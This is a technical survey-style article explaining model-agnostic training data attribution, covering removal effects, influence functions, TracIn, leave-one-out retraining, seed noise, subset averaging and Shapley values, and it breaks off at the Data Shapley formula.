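# Model-agnostic instance attribution: ranking training examples by their effect on a model treated as a black box

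## What it means to attribute a prediction to training examples

Instance attribution, which many authors call training data attribution, scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on something the trained model outputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statistics of linear regression, where a single outlier can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. Researchers now apply it to much larger models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that its uses include detecting test items that leaked into the training data and diagnosing model failures.

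A typical question is which training examples caused a given misclassification. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built a case in which they knew the answer. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. Scoring the training examples by influence exposed the cause. For a misclassified child picked at random, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children contributed to the error, and the fourth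 counteracted it. The model's coefficients did not expose the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child.

### Notation and the sign of a score

The training set is $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, where each $z_i$ is usually an input and its label. A learning algorithm takes a training set and a seed and returns a model with parameters $\theta_D$. The seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. The query $z_q$ is the test example or output whose dependence on the training data we want to study. The loss $L(z_q;\theta)$ is higher when the model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on the query. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a query and a training set and returns one real number per training example.

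The number that most methods try to estimate is the removal effect, the change in the query's loss when the training set lacks $z_i$ and the model trains again from the start:

$$\Delta_i = L(z_q;\theta_{D\setminus z_i}) - L(z_q;\theta_D).$$

If the loss is 0.40 with the example and 0.55 without it, the removal effect is +0.15, so the example helped. From here on, a positive score means that an example helped, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's convention. Examples with positive scores are called proponents, and those with negative scores are called opponents. For a group $S$ of examples, $\Delta_S$ is the same difference with all of $S$ left out at once.

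Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers can easily mistake a list of helpful examples for a list of harmful ones. Koh and Liang's published score measures the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so their helpful examples have negative scores. When the output of interest should be high, such as the log-odds of the correct class, a positive score keeps its meaning only if the subtraction is reversed.

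Two training runs on the same data with different seeds produce different losses, so for most modern models $\Delta_i$ makes sense only as an average over seeds. The noise around that average can hide the effect of a single example.

### Effect sizes, rankings and groups

People compute scores for different purposes, and a method that works for one may fail for another. Someone who wants to know how much a particular record affected a prediction needs the size of the effect, in units of loss or probability. Someone cleaning a dataset needs only a ranking, because the scores only determine the order in which a human inspects the examples. An economist who worries that a published result depends on a few observations needs the group of $k$ examples whose joint removal would change the estimate most.

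Taking the top $k$ examples from the ranking can give the wrong group, even when every single-example effect is exact.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points and a regression line. Point A has the largest effect of any single point, so a search that picks the best point first, and then adds to it, starts with A. The best group of three does not contain A. It consists of the three leftmost points, none of which matters as much as A alone, and without them the line goes flat. The reason is visible in the formula for the slope $\hat\beta$. With $x_i$ standing for the input after adjustment for any other covariates, and $r_i$ for the residual (the gap between the observed and fitted value), removing a group $S$ changes the slope by

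$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{s\in S} x_s r_s}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}.$$

The numerator is a sum over the removed points. The denominator depends on the remaining points and shrinks whenever a point with a large $x$ is removed, which magnifies the contribution of every removed point. Removing several points together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a point can look unimportant until others are removed.

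Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, describe two ways that adding up individual effects in linear regression can give the wrong effect for removing several points together. In amplification, which comes from duplicates and clusters of similar points, the joint effect is larger than the sum. If a point appears in $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$ (a measure between 0 and 1 of how far its inputs lie from the bulk of the data), removing all the copies has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, this factor is 6, whereas addition would give 2. Cancellation is the opposite, and removing the two points with the largest positive effects can then move the prediction less than removing only the one with the larger effect.

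Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in practice the joint effect of a set of related examples generally exceeds the sum of their individual effects. In a dataset with many near-copies, the effect of removing any single example may be close to zero, even though the copies together determine the prediction.

Checking every group takes too long. Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that testing all groups of 10 from 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group, and groups of 11 about four and a half years. Their fast, exact algorithm for the regression slope depends on the ratio above, so it does not work for an arbitrary model. A more general method is to remove the top example, refit, score the rest again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this picked more influential groups than one-pass selection on a regression task, a classification task and a small neural network. It fixes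 some cases of cancellation, but it cannot correct a wrong first pick, as in the five-point example, and Hu and colleagues prove that it fails for the duplicates.

### Two formulas that use gradients

Model-agnostic methods make most sense against the two families they compete with, both of which replace retraining with calculus.

An influence function estimates the removal effect from the final model alone. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss, and suppose that $z_i$ gains a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average. The minimum shifts slightly. Because the gradient of the weighted loss is zero at the old minimum and at the new one, differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the parameters move, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient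 of the query's loss turns a change in parameters into a change in loss:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$ is the training gradient, a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss on $z_i$ changes with each parameter. It is near zero for examples the model already fits well, so they get small scores. The query gradient $\nabla L(z_q;\hat\theta)$ is the corresponding vector for the loss on the query. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, where changing the parameters does little to raise the loss on the other training examples. Koh and Liang's score is this expression without the $1/n$ and with a minus sign.

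The derivation assumes that the loss has two derivatives in the parameters, that it is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which makes $H$ invertible, and that training has reached the minimum. Barez and colleagues note that neural networks rarely meet these conditions, because training usually stops short of a minimum and $H$ is often impossible or numerically unsafe to invert. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. A later reformulation drops the requirement of a minimum, but it estimates the response of a model held close to its present parameters and predictions, which differs from what retraining would give. Losses with kinks, such as that of a support vector machine classifier, need separate treatment. Koh and Liang found that the formula badly overestimated removal effects for this classifier until they substituted a smoothed version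 of the loss, after which estimated and true effects correlated at 0.95.

The formula is a first-order approximation even when every assumption holds. Hu and colleagues point out that in linear regression the true effect is the estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, so at a leverage of 0.4 the formula gives only 60 per cent of the true effect. The shortfall is worst for outliers, which are the points most likely to rank at the top of a correct list.

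Gradient tracking uses the history of training instead of its end point. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the best-known version, TracIn. Suppose that the model trains by gradient descent, one example at a time. A step on $z_i$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, and to first order this lowers the query's loss by $\eta$ times the dot product of the training and query gradients. Adding these reductions over all the steps that used $z_i$ gives its score. Nobody stores the parameters at every step, so the practical version takes a handful of checkpoints, copies of the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ saved along the way, and treats each example as if training had visited it once at each of them:

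$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z_q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_q;\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size in use around checkpoint $t$. A positive score means that steps on $z_i$ lowered the query's loss, so the score has the same sign as the removal effect. TracIn requires first derivatives, saved checkpoints and a record of the step sizes. It does not require a Hessian or convexity, and it works on a model that has not converged.

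TracIn has lighter requirements, but it also measures something different from the removal effect. In its idealised version, which counts every training step, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training. The scores therefore divide up the loss reduction from one run, whereas the removal effect depends on a second run trained without the example. If the training set contains two identical copies of an example, deleting either one may change nothing, as Garima and colleagues observe, and each copy then has a removal effect of zero. The checkpoint formula still gives both copies the same score, which can be large. Both results are valid, but it would be misleading to read a TracIn score as a removal effect.

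### What counts as model-agnostic

Both formulas require access to the model's internals to compute derivatives. A model-agnostic method needs only the ability to train, fine-tune or query a model, and no formula specific to its type. Such methods can work on a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier or a commercial model behind an interface, depending on which of these the user can do.

Methods described with the words "black-box" or "agnostic" do not always treat the model as a black box. Koh and Liang's title refers to "black-box predictions", but they use "black-box" for models whose predictions are hard to explain, and their method requires access to gradients and Hessian-vector products. Garima and colleagues describe TracIn as agnostic of architecture, but this is true only among models trained by gradient descent. Of the seven leading methods that Hammoudeh and Lowd compare,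 only the three that retrain the model apply to any model class: leave-one-out, averaging over random subsets, and the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over training subsets of every size.

Sorting methods by the access they need is more useful. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish analysts who can rerun the training algorithm, analysts who have checkpoints, and analysts who have only the finished model. They add that what an analyst can study depends on this access. Retraining lets an analyst study how the algorithm responds to an example, checkpoints allow the study of one path through training, and the finished model allows only the study of its own sensitivity to the example. Gradient tracking falls in the checkpoint category. Model-agnostic work needs a slightly different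 division, into four levels.

At the **full retraining** level, the analyst has the training set and can run the learning algorithm on any part of it. This is the only level at which the analyst can directly measure the effect of removing training examples, and it requires only that the model can be trained. The drawback is the number of training runs needed.

**Fine-tuning through an interface.** The analyst can submit data, have an existing model train further on it, and see the outputs or losses of the result, but has no access to the parameters. Because the original training is over, the analyst cannot measure a removal effect. Wei and colleagues propose a substitute for finished models. They train the model further on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without $z_i$, then average the difference in output over several seeds. The run on the full dataset is needed because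 a model that has not converged will change with further training whether or not $z_i$ is present. Wei and colleagues designed the procedure for analysts who hold the model's parameters, but it does not require reading them.

With access only to output queries, the analyst can run the model on chosen inputs (a forward pass) and record the outputs. These queries don't change the model, so any claim about the training data has to rely on something else, such as a simpler model that imitates the first and takes little compute to retrain.

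An analyst who has only the training examples and the output in question can compare the two. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, which finds the longest stretches of a language model's answer that occur word for word in a training corpus of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They class it as a tool for retrieving text that the model may have memorised, as distinct from attribution in the influence-function sense. That seems right, because a matching passage shows that the text was available to learn from, but not whether the answer would have changed without it.

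Scores computed with less access are generally less closely connected to the removal effect. A score from the third or fourth level may still rank examples usefully, but showing this requires tests against retrained models.

### Two tests of a set of scores

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, comes from Park and colleagues. The evaluator trains models on many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and records each model's output on the query. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between those outputs and the predictions obtained by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset, averaged over queries. (When positive scores mean help, the output has to be one that rises as the prediction improves, such as the loss with its sign reversed.)

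The remove-and-retrain test is more direct. The evaluator deletes the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the output changes. When the evaluator deletes the same number of examples for each method, the better method is the one that produces the larger change.

The LDS compares ranks, so a high LDS is no evidence that the scores are the right size. A method whose scores were all ten times too large would do just as well. The LDS also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. Hu and colleagues question whether a high LDS indicates a better method or only one that shares this assumption, and their results on duplicates and cancellation give the concern some support. Park and colleagues had already argued that nearly all existing methods are additive anyway, and that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable figure,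 although the measurement has errors of its own. Remove-and-retrain does not assume additivity and more closely matches the problem of finding an influential group, but it tests only the highest-ranked examples. Its results also vary with the randomness of training, so in their neural network experiment Hu and colleagues trained five models with different seeds, with and without the chosen examples, and averaged the differences.

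## Retraining without one example at a time

Leave-one-out measures the removal effect directly. The analyst trains a model on the full training set and records its loss on the query, then trains a new model from scratch without $z_1$ and records its loss on the same query. The second loss minus the first is $\Delta_1$. Repeating this for $z_2$ through $z_n$ gives every example a score and takes $n+1$ training runs in total. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and an analyst who keeps all the models can compute the scores for a new query with one forward pass through each.

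Leave-one-out works with any learner because it doesn't use parameters or gradients. However, it requires many training runs, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as typically infeasible to compute. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have an exact shortcut. Hammoudeh and Lowd think that a layperson can understand the method, and connect this with its use in checking whether algorithmic decisions are fair.

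### Case deletion in regression

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the method to *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), where Cook and Weisberg called it case deletion. Cook had already proposed the core idea in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977), which was to refit a regression with the $i$-th point deleted and measure how far the estimated coefficients move. The worry behind this work was that a fitted model can reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationships in the data, as Cook and Weisberg explain in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*.

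Cook's measure seems to require $n+1$ regressions, but for least squares a single fit is enough. Write $X$ for the matrix of inputs, $x_i$ for the inputs of point $i$, $r_i$ for its residual and $h_i$ for its leverage. The coefficients without point $i$ are then exactly

$$\hat\beta_{-i} = \hat\beta - \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\, r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Everything on the right comes from the fit to the full data. The division by $1-h_i$ is the correction that the influence function leaves out. Cook then summarised the movement of all $p$ coefficients in one number, now known as Cook's distance:

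$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error. The first factor is large when the point lies far from the fitted line, and the second when its inputs are unusual. A point with $t_i = 1$ and a leverage of 0.9 has the same distance as one with $t_i = 5.2$ and a leverage of 0.25, although a plot of residuals would draw attention only to the latter.

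Cook tried the measure on a dataset that relates employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year with the largest effect was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. Removing it would move the estimates to the edge of their 35 per cent confidence region, whereas Cook wrote that in an uncomplicated analysis, removing any one point should leave them well inside a region of about 10 per cent. An analyst looking only for the most extreme residual or the most extreme inputs would have missed 1951, because $t_i$ was largest for 1956 and leverage was highest for 1962.

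Most learners have no such formula, and for them leave-one-out means actually training the model again.

### Two duplicates and a distinct example

Suppose a training set contains two duplicate examples, A and B, and a distinct example, C. The model's score on the query is 0.8 if at least one of A and B is present, plus 0.2 if C is present. Higher scores are better, so the effect of a removal is the score with all three examples minus the score after the removal.

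| Left out | Score | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | – |
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1.0 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 0.2. It ranks C first, though most of the model's performance comes from what A and B have in common. The three scores add up to 0.2, but removing all three examples lowers performance by 1.0.

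All three scores correctly measure the effect of removing one example, but an example can score zero even when the model learned from it. Someone who cleaned the dataset by deleting every example with a score of zero would delete both copies and lose 0.8. This is an extreme case of the amplification that Hu and colleagues describe.

Leaving out pairs as well as single examples would reveal the effect of A and B, but a third copy would mask it again. On real datasets, leave-one-out also ranks groups of examples poorly for boosted decision trees.

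### Noise from the seed

The table leaves out the effect of the random seed. In a large training set, removing one example can easily change the model less than changing the seed does. In that case, the difference between a single run with the example and a single run without it comes mostly from the seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe this as a low signal-to-noise ratio.

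The remedy is to average, and the number of runs follows from the variance of an average. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the query's loss from one seed to another. The analyst trains $k$ models with the example and $k$ without it, all with independent seeds, and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has variance $\tau^2/k$, so the difference has variance $2\tau^2/k$. For a standard error of $\sigma$, the analyst needs

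$$\frac{2\tau^2}{k} = \sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{2\tau^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The learner and the data determine $\tau$, and the analyst chooses only $\sigma$. The number of runs per example therefore grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The same $k$ runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own $k$ runs without it. The total is $(n+1)k$ runs, which is on the order of $n/\sigma^2$, the rate that Hammoudeh and Lowd give.

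In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example raises it by 0.001. Estimating that effect with a standard error of half its size requires 800 runs with the example and 800 without. Scoring 1,000 examples this way takes about 800,000 runs.

A larger dataset requires more retraining runs because there are more examples to score and each has a smaller effect. In the influence function formula, the effect of one example shrinks roughly as $1/n$. If the noise between seeds stays the same, $\sigma$ has to shrink at that rate too, so the number of runs per example grows as $n^2$ and the total as $n^3$.

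An analyst who only wants a ranking needs fewer full-data runs, because error in the full-data average shifts every score by the same amount. The analyst can also reduce the number of runs by using the same seed with and without the example, so that part of the noise cancels. If the paired losses have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference falls to $2\tau^2(1-\rho)/k$, and with $\rho = 0.9$ the 800 runs above become 80.

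But pairing is fragile. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that when the batch size is fixed, removing one example can change the step at which later examples appear, so that two runs with the same seed no longer process the data in the same order. Even if the order is kept the same, training can be so chaotic that a tiny change moves the parameters to a different region. The correlation then falls towards zero, and pairing has little benefit.

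### Measured effects of single removals

Researchers had found that influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly on neural networks, often with correlations near zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this may be because the retrained models used to judge the estimates are too noisy, not because the estimates are bad.

They tested this on a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. They trained it with 500 seeds on the full data, then with 500 seeds after removing each of four examples in turn. They predicted the effect of each removal with unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the whole training run to find how the final parameters depend on the weight of one example. Predicted and actual outputs had a correlation close to zero for individual models, but the correlation between their averages rose with the number of seeds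 and approached 0.9 in the hundreds. The full-data and retrained models used independent seeds, so pairing did not produce the agreement. However, they removed only four examples, and four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers reach a correlation of 0.9 about one time in twenty, so the steady rise with more seeds is better evidence than the final figure.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a larger test on a language model. They took 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and randomly chose 50 of them for removal before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all 1,024 sequences and then 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen sequences each time. This took $50 \times (1+50) = 2{,}550$ training runs. All 51 runs for a given seed used the same starting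 parameters and data order. To keep a removal from shifting later batches, they deleted the sequence from its own batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven.

The queries were 487 held-out blocks of text. For each query and each removed sequence, Li and colleagues averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. They compared these averages with the scores of two influence-function methods, which they had also averaged over the 50 full-data models. Both methods compress each training gradient and approximate the Hessian. LoGRA stores the compressed gradient as it is. LoRIF, their own method, stores it as a product of smaller matrices, and the space saved allows a less severe compression to begin with. For each query they computed the Spearman rank correlation between scores and measured effects across the 50 removals, and then averaged over queries:

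| Method | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.3648 | 0.3529 to 0.3767 |
| LoRIF | 0.3966 | 0.3847 to 0.4082 |

Both correlations are well above zero, so the effects of single examples on a language model are measurable and gradient methods partly predict them. The removed sequences were drawn at random, so the result does not depend on a few sequences chosen for their high scores. However, a correlation below 0.4 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Errors in the two methods and the noise that remains after 50 seeds must both lower the correlations, since even perfect scores would not correlate perfectly with noisy measurements. The intervals come from resampling the queries while keeping the same 50 sequences and the same seeds, so they do not cover the uncertainty from drawing those particular sequences.

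Even this experiment covers only a small part of a full leave-one-out analysis. Scoring all 1,024 sequences with 50 seeds would have taken 51,250 runs. The same design would need more than 11 million runs on the full corpus of 232,585 sequences. Each run would take far longer, and the effects would be smaller.

### Removal as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training, which averaging over seeds treats as a nuisance. In their account, a training set determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run is one draw from it. Removing an example changes the distribution, and attribution should predict that whole change, not only the change in the average.

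Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query's output over training runs on $D$, and $P_{D\setminus z_i}$ the distribution without $z_i$. The distributional influence of $z_i$ is a measure of the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_i) = \mathrm{Diff}\left(P_D,\; P_{D\setminus z_i}\right).$$

The analyst chooses the measure. The difference in means is the seed-averaged removal effect, apart from the sign. The difference in variances shows whether the example makes the model's output more or less consistent from run to run. The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to both, because it measures how far outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that removing an example leaves the mean output at 0.5 but widens the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.20. The seed-averaged removal effect is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 if both distributions are normal.

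Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression problem with one input. Removing one point shifted the mean prediction more than removing any other. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and that neighbour ranked first by the Wasserstein measure but lower by average effect.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random groups of training examples, retrained, and ranked the groups by each measure, using the concrete data and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The top tenth by size of mean shift and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 47 per cent of their groups on the concrete data and 54 per cent on MNIST. For mean shift and change in variance, the overlap was 8 and 11 per cent, about what two unrelated rankings would give. A method could therefore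 predict average effects perfectly and still fail to find the data that makes a model unstable. The usual form of the LDS would not detect this failure, because it tests only predictions of the average. When the same study scored several gradient methods on changes in variance, all except unrolled differentiation did poorly.

The right target depends on who is asking. Someone who plants harmful examples in a public dataset doesn't know the seed of the model that will train on it, so the relevant target is the average effect over seeds. A developer who wants repeatable results has reason to examine the variance. The hardest questions are about one particular model, such as whether the system now in use would have rejected an applicant if a certain record had been missing from its training data. Retraining without the record, using the same seed, gives an answer, but if training is chaotic,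 a trivial change such as a different batch boundary might have given another. The distributional answer is the probability of rejection with and without the record. It is more stable, but it describes the training procedure and doesn't establish what this one model would have done.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer some evidence that averaging influence scores over seeds helps even when the seed is known. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used influence functions to choose 5,000 training images whose removal should lower the validation loss. They chose the images either separately for each seed, using the scores from that seed's model, or by average score over ten seeds. They then retrained without the chosen images, using the same seeds. Both methods improved test accuracy, and averaging improved it more on average. This fits their view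 that influence functions predict the distribution of results across training runs better than they predict any single run. A simpler explanation is that an average of ten noisy estimates is less noisy than one.

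## Averaging over random training subsets

A leave-one-out run that omits $z_1$ contributes nothing to the score of $z_2$. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) omitted a random 30 per cent of the training set from each run, so that each run helped to score many examples. They were testing a theory that neural networks must memorise rare training examples to do well on similar rare cases in the test set, which required estimating the effect of every training image on every test image. They calculated that leave-one-out would take millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000 images, even with a standard error as large as 0.1. Random subsets reduced this to thousands.

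### One set of models for every example

The analyst draws $K$ random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, each containing $m$ of the $n$ training examples, then trains a model on each and records its loss on the query. Let $K_i$ be the number of subsets that contain $z_i$. To score $z_i$, the analyst subtracts the average loss of the models that had the example from the average loss of those that did not:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{1}{K-K_i}\sum_{k:\,z_i\notin D_k} L(z_q;\theta_{D_k}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k:\,z_i\in D_k} L(z_q;\theta_{D_k}).$$

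This is the general form that Hammoudeh and Lowd give. Feldman and Zhang worked with classifiers and compared the share of correct answers, which is equivalent to using a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Scoring $z_2$ uses the same $K$ losses, regrouped by whether each subset contains $z_2$. If each subset holds 70 per cent of the data, every run counts towards the "with" average for 70 per cent of the examples and the "without" average for the rest, so it contributes to all $n$ scores. Like leave-one-out, the method works with any learner, including boosted trees, and a new query takes only forward passes.

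No two of these models need differ by exactly one example, so it may seem odd that the result estimates a leave-one-out effect. The logic is that of a randomised trial, in which the treated and untreated patients are different people but alike on average. The models that had $z_i$ trained on it and $m-1$ random others. The models that lacked it trained on $m$ random others. One extra ordinary example hardly matters when $m$ is large, so the two groups differ systematically only in $z_i$. As $K$ grows, the score therefore approaches

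$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[L(z_q;\theta_S) - L(z_q;\theta_{S\cup z_i})\right],$$

where $S$ is a random set of $m-1$ other examples and the average also covers the seed. The expression in brackets is the leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on the training set $S\cup z_i$. In their proof, Feldman and Zhang allow for the extra example by training half the models on subsets of size $m-1$. In practice they found the two sizes essentially identical and used only one, which halved the number of runs.

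They set $m$ to $0.7n$ in every experiment. This is a compromise, because larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the effect on the full training set but leave fewer models trained without each example. They used 4,000 runs each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. (Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey lists CIFAR-10 instead of CIFAR-100.)

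### Sampling error

With $K = 4{,}000$ and an inclusion rate of 0.7, about 2,800 models have a given example and 1,200 lack it. Suppose that the output on the query has a standard deviation of 0.4 across models, as it does when 80 per cent of them classify the query correctly. The standard error of the score is then

$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{1}{2800}+\frac{1}{1200}} \approx 0.014.$$

An effect of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from this noise. An effect of 0.03 would stand out if the analyst had chosen the example in advance, but not in a long ranking, because among 50,000 examples with no effect, the highest score would typically be around 0.06.

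As before, halving the error takes four times as many runs, or 16,000. The error also depends on the inclusion rate. At a rate of 0.99, only 40 of the 4,000 models would lack the example, and the standard error would rise to about 0.06.

Leave-one-out would need 1,680 runs per example to reach the same standard error with the same spread of outputs, or about 84 million runs for 50,000 examples. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because random subsets add to the variation between seeds. Still, the error in subset averaging does not depend on the number of examples scored.

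Feldman and Zhang checked their estimates by running the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. They selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15 and on itself by at least 0.25. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of the pairs in each list appeared in the other. Much of the disagreement came from pairs close to a threshold.

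They also retrained without the selected training images. For CIFAR-100, the final estimates produced 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, averaged over 100 runs. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The training images with the largest scores therefore had real and specific effects. The test did not cover the millions of scores below the threshold, most of which are too small to measure with 4,000 models.

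Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster version of the method, which failed. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with a self-effect above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect.

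Later studies have often used fewer models. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) scored examples containing a rare digit using 100 models, each trained on 80 per cent of 40,000 examples. Only about 20 models lacked any given example, so the standard error was a quarter of the spread in outputs. The ten highest-scoring examples had each appeared exactly once in the training set, which fits the theory, but with so few models only large effects can be trusted. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared the outputs of models trained with and without an example using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, rather than a difference in averages.

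### Why subset size changes the ranking

More runs reduce the sampling error, but the score can still differ from the effect of removing an example from the full training set. In the three-example case, either duplicate, A or B, is enough for a score of 0.8, and C adds 0.2. If each example enters each training run independently with probability $p$, adding A makes a difference only when B is absent, which happens with probability $1-p$. The expected effect of A is therefore $0.8(1-p)$. B has the same expected effect, and C always has an effect of 0.2.

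A and B each score 0.24 at $p = 0.7$, which ranks them above C, but 0.08 at $p = 0.9$, which ranks them below it. The order changes at $p = 0.75$, and as $p$ approaches 1 the scores of A, B and C approach their leave-one-out values of 0, 0 and 0.2. A published ranking from 70 per cent subsets may therefore put duplicated examples above distinct ones when a ranking from 90 per cent subsets would do the reverse, and each ranking would be correct for its subset size.

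Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times on random selections from 1,500 question-and-answer records, including each record with probability 0.5. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, each with one original answer and four copies in which a single token had changed. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates more closely, with an average of 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, against 0.07 for the unique ones. A record's effect on its own loss was therefore a misleading measure of how well the models had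 memorised it.

The drop is smaller than the three-example case would predict. If five copies were perfect substitutes, one copy would matter only when the other four were all absent, which happens one time in 16 at $p = 0.5$. The score would fall to about 6 per cent of a unique record's score. It fell only to 35 per cent, so an extra near-copy usually still had some effect on the model.

Meeus and colleagues found that the full list of scores for a record can reveal duplicates that its own score does not show. The largest effect on the loss was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. They also used this ratio to find pairs of almost identical photographs in CIFAR-10.

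Small subsets can also reveal effects that do not appear in subsets close in size to the full training set. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted harmful images in CIFAR-10 to make a model misclassify a test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change the wrong prediction, because enough planted images remained. The prediction changed only in subsets with about 10 to 50 per cent of the data. Since the informative range was unknown in advance, they proposed averaging over many subset sizes.

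### Shapley, Banzhaf and other weightings

The score on the query after training on $S$ is $U(S)$, and higher is better. The marginal contribution of $z_i$ to $S$ is $U(S\cup z_i)-U(S)$. Several methods average marginal contributions over subsets and differ only in how they weight each subset size. Game theorists call such averages semivalues. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection? (2026)* describes each semivalue as the expected marginal contribution to a subset whose size follows a particular probability distribution.

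**Data Shapley** gives every size the same weight. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted it from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the reward of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are training examples:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus z_i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup z_i)-U(S)\right].$$

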